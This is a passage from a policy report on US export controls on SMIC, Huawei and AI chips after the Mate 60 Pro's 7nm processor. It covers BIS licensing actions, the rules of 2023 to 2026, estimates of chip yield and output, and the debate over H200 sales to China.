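The House demands would have closed some of these gaps. A general denial policy for SMIC would have removed the "uniquely required" test, and revoking licences would have stopped deliveries under old approvals. Applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to SMIC would have had the most effect on its future purchases. The rule already restricted the chips that SMIC could sell to Huawei. Extending it to SMIC would also have restricted the machines that other companies, including foreign ones, could sell to SMIC.

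None of this could take back equipment that SMIC already owned. Allen doubted that even a complete listing of SMIC, with licenses denied for all products, would shut its two advanced plants. He saw a clear way to shut them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands suddenly and simultaneously restricted sales to all of China, especially of raw materials. Sanctions, import bars and criminal charges might have deterred SMIC or its suppliers, but would not have closed a loophole in the equipment rules.

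### What the Commerce Department did

In BIS's first public reply, a spokesperson defended the restrictions imposed since 2019, saying they had "knocked Huawei down", and said the bureau was seeking more information on the "purported 7nm chip". On 4 October, Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and said, "We need different tools" (Lim, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*, 2023). She declined to discuss any investigation. On 11 December she promised the "strongest action possible".

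Raimondo also wanted more money for BIS, which had just over 300 employees and, she complained, the same budget as ten years earlier. Gallagher, McCaul and another House Republican, Elise Stefanik, replied that resources alone would not fix the problem. They had a point about the wording of SMIC's listing, which BIS could change without more money. But a bureau of that size could hardly trace every shell company. Allen had criticised Congress that autumn for preparing to cut BIS's budget in real terms.

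In its first known action against SMIC, the department privately sent dozens of letters to American suppliers in late 2023, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, the unit that runs SMIC's most advanced plant. Alper and Freifeld revealed this for Reuters in February 2024 in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. Many companies had already stopped, but the letters halted millions of dollars' worth of shipments from at least one supplier, Entegris, which makes filters, gases and chemicals for chip factories. Entegris had been supplying the plant under a valid licence for more than a year after the October 2022 controls.

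Without the letters, licences issued between November 2020 and April 2021 could have run until late 2024 or early 2025. Lita Shon-Roy, head of the market research firm Techcet, told Reuters that a sudden loss of American supplies could interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on the plant's stocks. But she expected SMIC South to find most of the chemicals and parts it needed in China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

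On 7 May 2024 the department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. It confirmed only that it had withdrawn "certain licenses", but Clarke's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* reports that both companies disclosed the revocations in regulatory filings. McCaul and Rubio had long demanded this step. It probably had little effect on Huawei's phones, because Qualcomm could supply only 4G chips and already expected that business to end. Intel's chips went into Huawei's computers, which shipped at a rate of about five million a year. The licences covered finished chips, not the tools for making them, so revoking them did not address how SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S. By June 2025 Huawei was selling a laptop with its own SMIC-made processor.

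McCaul wrote to Estevez again on 4 November 2024, this time about SMIC's other plants. McCaul (2024) complained that only SMIC South faced a presumption of denial. BIS might refuse to license a machine for SMIC South and then approve the same machine for a neighbouring SMIC plant, even though a wafer bridge (an enclosed link for moving wafers) connected the two. He asked BIS to inspect every SMIC plant in China, and to pause all of SMIC's licences if Beijing refused a full audit.

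McCaul also called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun", because a plant under the licensing rules should have lacked the American tools and parts it needed. That inference is too strong, since SMIC had bought many of its machines before October 2022 and some American supplies, such as Entegris's, continued to arrive legally afterwards. The progress is stronger evidence that SMIC made unlicensed sales to Huawei than that it diverted equipment from its other plants. The wafer bridge was still a reasonable concern, because BIS could do little to check where a machine or wafer went after delivery.

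Four weeks later, on 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) extended the presumption of denial for SMIC to everything covered by US export rules, except items for making 200mm wafers, an older and smaller size, at plants that use that size. BIS kept more room for case-by-case approval at seven other SMIC units. Work on a rule of this size must have begun well before McCaul's November letter, so the letter is very unlikely to have caused it.

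BIS also brought SMIC and several of its units, including SMIC South, under a new version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking equipment. A machine made abroad could now need an American licence just because it contained a chip made with American equipment. In *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, Friedman, O'Casey and Xing (2024) noted that most foreign machines containing chips were likely to meet this test. But BIS generally exempted countries that could control such equipment themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. Companies from those two countries were SMIC's most important foreign suppliers, so Washington still depended on their governments to stop the sales.

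The same rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. They included chipmakers and toolmakers that BIS thought likely to help Huawei produce advanced chips, such as SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiCarrier. This was close to what Rubio had requested almost fifteen months earlier.

### Which demands the government met

By late 2026 the government had adopted much of what the House members wanted on licensing, mostly more than a year after they asked. It had not publicly taken any of the overtly punitive steps they had requested.

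| Demand of September 2023 | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full blocking sanctions | Not met | SMIC was on a Treasury list that restricts investment, but its assets were not frozen |
| Bar on imports of SMIC chips | Not met | No public action |
| Foreign Direct Product Rule for SMIC and all its units | Partly met | December 2024, for some units and with exemptions for allies |
| Denial of all Huawei licences, including for Honor | Partly met | Stricter treatment of Huawei, but not of Honor |
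| Denial of all SMIC licences | Largely met | December 2024, with exceptions for older production and some units |
| Revocation of all existing licences | Partly met | Suspensions for SMIC South in 2023 and some Huawei revocations in 2024 |
| Criminal charges against executives | Not met | No public charges over the chip |
| Listing of Huawei's other suppliers (Rubio) | Largely met | December 2024 |

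The department has since used its suspension letters against another Chinese chipmaker. In April 2026 it ordered several American toolmakers to halt some shipments to two plants belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, Freifeld reported for Reuters. US officials believed the plants might make China's most sophisticated chips.

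## What did the finding imply for US policy on AI chips?

The October 2022 controls denied Chinese companies the best AI chips and tried to stop Chinese factories from making substitutes. If the factories succeeded anyway, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, would lose many customers to the sales ban without China losing much computing power. The Kirin 9000S made that outcome look more likely because a Chinese factory had made it with a 7nm process. TSMC had also used a 7nm process to make Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that the United States no longer let China buy.

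Two days before the phone went on sale, the chairman of iFlytek, a large Chinese AI company, told a conference that Huawei's AI chips now matched the A100. Gregory Allen of CSIS thought this mattered more strategically than the phone. But iFlytek had an interest in making the claim. The Entity List had restricted its access to American chips since 2019, and three Huawei directors were working with the company. A year earlier, Chinese academics had tested Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found their hardware inferior to Western rivals on nearly every measure. The chairman's claim was also only about the chip's performance, and he did not say which factory had made it.

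Even a Huawei chip as good as Nvidia's would not have displaced Nvidia quickly. Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to solve many problems that CUDA already solves.

### What analysts wanted Washington to do

Patel and colleagues thought the controls were failing and that only much broader ones would work. They proposed limits on DUV machines, the servicing of machines already installed, light-sensitive chemicals, and tools for etching, coating and inspecting wafers. They believed these measures together could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks".

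Allen agreed that the controls had come too late and let too much through, but he did not think they were useless, because a policy can miss some of its aims and still slow an opponent. He wanted better enforcement, and he also wanted the United States and its allies to stop their companies from helping Chinese toolmakers, whose machines might one day make the controls irrelevant. Schleich and Reinsch, also at CSIS, were the most confident that the controls still worked. Their argument depended on SMIC making few 7nm chips, and Huawei's later shipments are strong evidence against that.

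The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought Washington was overreacting. In Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law*, published in October 2023, he argued that the phone should have surprised nobody, because TSMC had already made 7nm chips with DUV machines and SMIC had already made mining chips. He also argued that SMIC was almost certainly not making the new processor economically. He considered the old 10nm threshold arbitrary, since the same equipment could make 7nm chips. He thought the important threshold was 5nm and the most important control was the ban on EUV machines.

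Thompson based his case on the cost of transistors. By his figures, TSMC charged about $1.45 per billion at 7nm and $1.74 at 5nm, where it first depended on EUV, but only $1.31 on its improved 3nm process. A country without EUV would miss those later savings and fall further behind each year, so he thought the results to judge were "the capabilities of 2030 and beyond". ChinaTalk reported his related argument that pushing ahead at the leading edge would prolong China's dependence on foreign technology.

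Thompson largely agreed with Patel and colleagues about what SMIC's machines could do, but not about their limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach an economical 5nm process without EUV, given enough subsidy, whereas Thompson regarded 5nm as the barrier. SMIC's N+3 process falls short of TSMC's 5nm, which so far supports Thompson's view. It does not settle how much AI computing power China could build from 7nm chips alone, because that depends on how many chips it can make.

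### Could SMIC make ten million AI chips a year?

Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than ten million working chips a year the size of Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, even if half the chips made were defective. Allen also estimated "perhaps 10 million" AI chips a year. Both estimates are based on SMIC devoting its planned 7nm capacity to AI chips, and both depend heavily on yield.

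The H100 has an area of 8.14 cm², more than seven times that of the Kirin 9000S, so the formula used earlier for the phone chip, yield = e^(−DA), gives a much lower yield at the same defect density. At Patel and colleagues' 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 32% of chips this size would work. At the 0.65 implied by Allen's 50% yield for the phone chip, e^(−0.65 × 8.14), or about 0.5%, would work.

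In practice, chipmakers can sell many AI chips that have defects. Much of an AI chip consists of identical cores, so the maker can switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's main version of the H100 has 132 of its 144 cores active. The last column of the table shows roughly how much this helps, assuming that defects in half of the chip's area do no harm. A wafer has room for about 63 chips of this size, so 30,000 wafers a month would produce 22.7 million chips a year if every chip worked.

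| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | Large chip yield | Large chips a year | Large chips a year with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 86% | 32% | 7.3 million | 12.8 million (57% yield) |
| 0.65 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1 million | 1.6 million (7% yield) |

Ten million was therefore possible, but only with the lower defect density, effective repair and a factory that made nothing else. Allen's two estimates are hard to reconcile unless most of SMIC's rejected phone chips were too slow or power-hungry rather than broken. In 2023 SMIC was also producing far less than the assumed volume, and Huawei wanted much of that output for phones.

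### The rules of October 2023

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded a threshold of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on many chips together, so slow links leave the processors idle. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Nvidia could legally have sold China a chip with ten times the H100's computing power, as long as its links stayed below the limit.

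Allen saw a different problem with a fixed limit. His sources put the penalty for training large models on the slower-linked chips at 10% to 30% and expected it to grow. Huawei faced no such limit on its own designs, and it could improve them without a finer manufacturing process. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, had said Nvidia's chips had become 1,000 times better at training AI models in ten years, with finer processes accounting for a factor of only about 2.5. If the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China did not improve while Huawei's did, Chinese companies would eventually do better to buy from Huawei, even if its chips came from an older process, and the limit would then protect Huawei's home market more than American security.

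On 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone's launch, BIS dropped its link-speed test and began requiring a licence for data centre chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. The H800 scores more than three times as high.

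BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is the same score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a Chinese buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small, advanced chips that each scored below 4,800.

On the same day, BIS extended the equipment rules to more types of machine and the licence requirements to more countries, to make it harder to route equipment to China through a third country. It also restricted sales of some older ASML lithography machines to advanced Chinese factories. The restricted machines included models in the series that TSMC had used for its first 7nm process. Patel and colleagues had called those machines an obvious loophole.

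The phone had little influence on the limits on AI chips. Nvidia had announced the A800 in November 2022, and the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that the Commerce Department was considering restrictions on it. The department had also been working with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment controls since early 2023. The phone may have strengthened the case for covering the older lithography machines, which had just proved useful to SMIC, but the main evidence for that is the timing.

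Thompson thought the alarm over the phone was misguided, but he still considered the A800 and H800 a real gap in the controls. TSMC made the H800 with EUV, so China was buying chips it could not make itself. The new rule closed that gap, but it set another fixed limit, so Allen's objection applied to it too.

### TSMC's dies and Korean memory

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's leading AI chip, and found that TSMC had made its processor die, despite the 2020 rules. According to Reuters, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. According to a March 2025 CSIS paper by Allen, TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's front companies.

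The finding weakened the most worrying inference from the Mate 60 Pro. The phone had proved that SMIC could make a good 7nm processor, and many people expected Chinese-made AI chips to follow. SMIC did make some, but a year later Huawei still relied on Taiwanese dies for at least part of its supply. Front companies ordering from TSMC had become as serious a problem for the controls as SMIC's progress.

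In January 2025 BIS responded with new duties for foundries, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip unless its designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise by one of a few permitted routes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), BIS narrowed those routes in November 2026, basing the restrictions partly on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

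An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of it. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues noted that no rule restricted the equipment for making HBM or for joining it to a processor. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM itself to China, including memory that Korean companies made with American technology.

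Huawei had built up a stock by then. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had found older Samsung and SK Hynix memory, along with more TSMC dies, in samples of the next chip, the Ascend 910C. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had concluded that memory was becoming the main limit on Ascend production. The shortage continues. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese memory maker produces HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei sells its own HBM without saying who makes it.

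Estimates of Ascend output have remained far below ten million. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Others thought the number was several times higher. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including those in about 600,000 finished 910C chips, which contain two dies each. These plans don't show SMIC's yield, because Huawei may not meet them and some of the dies may come from the TSMC stockpile. But even if Huawei meets them in full, its output will be about a sixth of what the 2023 estimates gave as possible.

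Huawei is selling everything it can make. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company brought forward its plans for new Ascend chips in September 2026 while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand.

### The decision to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800 on the 2023 measure, more than three times the licensing threshold.

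Huawei's progress was central to the argument for selling American chips to China. Bloomberg reported that officials saw little added security risk because Huawei already offered a comparable system, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They expected Huawei to be able to make a few million 910Cs in 2026. Supporters also argued that selling American chips would keep Chinese developers on CUDA and deny Huawei the revenue to improve. Allen had made a similar prediction in 2023, that once Huawei's chips were good enough, a fixed limit on Nvidia would mainly help Huawei.

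Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) that Huawei was falling further behind. He estimated that, even on generous assumptions about its production, Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's published plans included no single chip that would match the H200 until late 2027. McGuire argued that H200 sales would add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them, giving China computing power it could not otherwise get.

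McGuire was more convincing about quantity. The CloudMatrix competes with Nvidia's 72-chip systems by using more than five times as many processors, which is a poor solution for a company that cannot make enough of them. The shortage Huawei admitted to in 2026 also fits his account better than the officials' expectation of plentiful supply. But his percentages are relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales, so they don't measure how much of China's own demand Huawei can meet or indicate how quickly a guaranteed home market would help it improve. The late-2027 date has also changed, because Huawei has since moved the training version of its planned Ascend 960 forward by three quarters.

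Both sides had assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy. BIS began reviewing H200 applications individually in January 2026, and Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

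The Chinese government was holding up the chips because it wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. In August it let in the first deliveries under its own case-by-case import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States was by then thought to have allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

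Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200-family chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

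The sales therefore did little to hold Huawei back. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. American limits helped create this opportunity for Chinese chip designers, but by 2026 Beijing was maintaining it.

### Policy in late 2026

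Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on shipping chips to China did not prevent. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

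The rule also requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that the chips will be diverted to China. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies in those countries.

The Commerce Department did not write the rule itself, and BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement. Axios had reported that the department delayed action for a year because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared raising trade tensions with China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Washington tightened access to rented chips but kept its policy of licensing H200 sales to China. On 2 December, Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators would question Lutnick about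 those sales.
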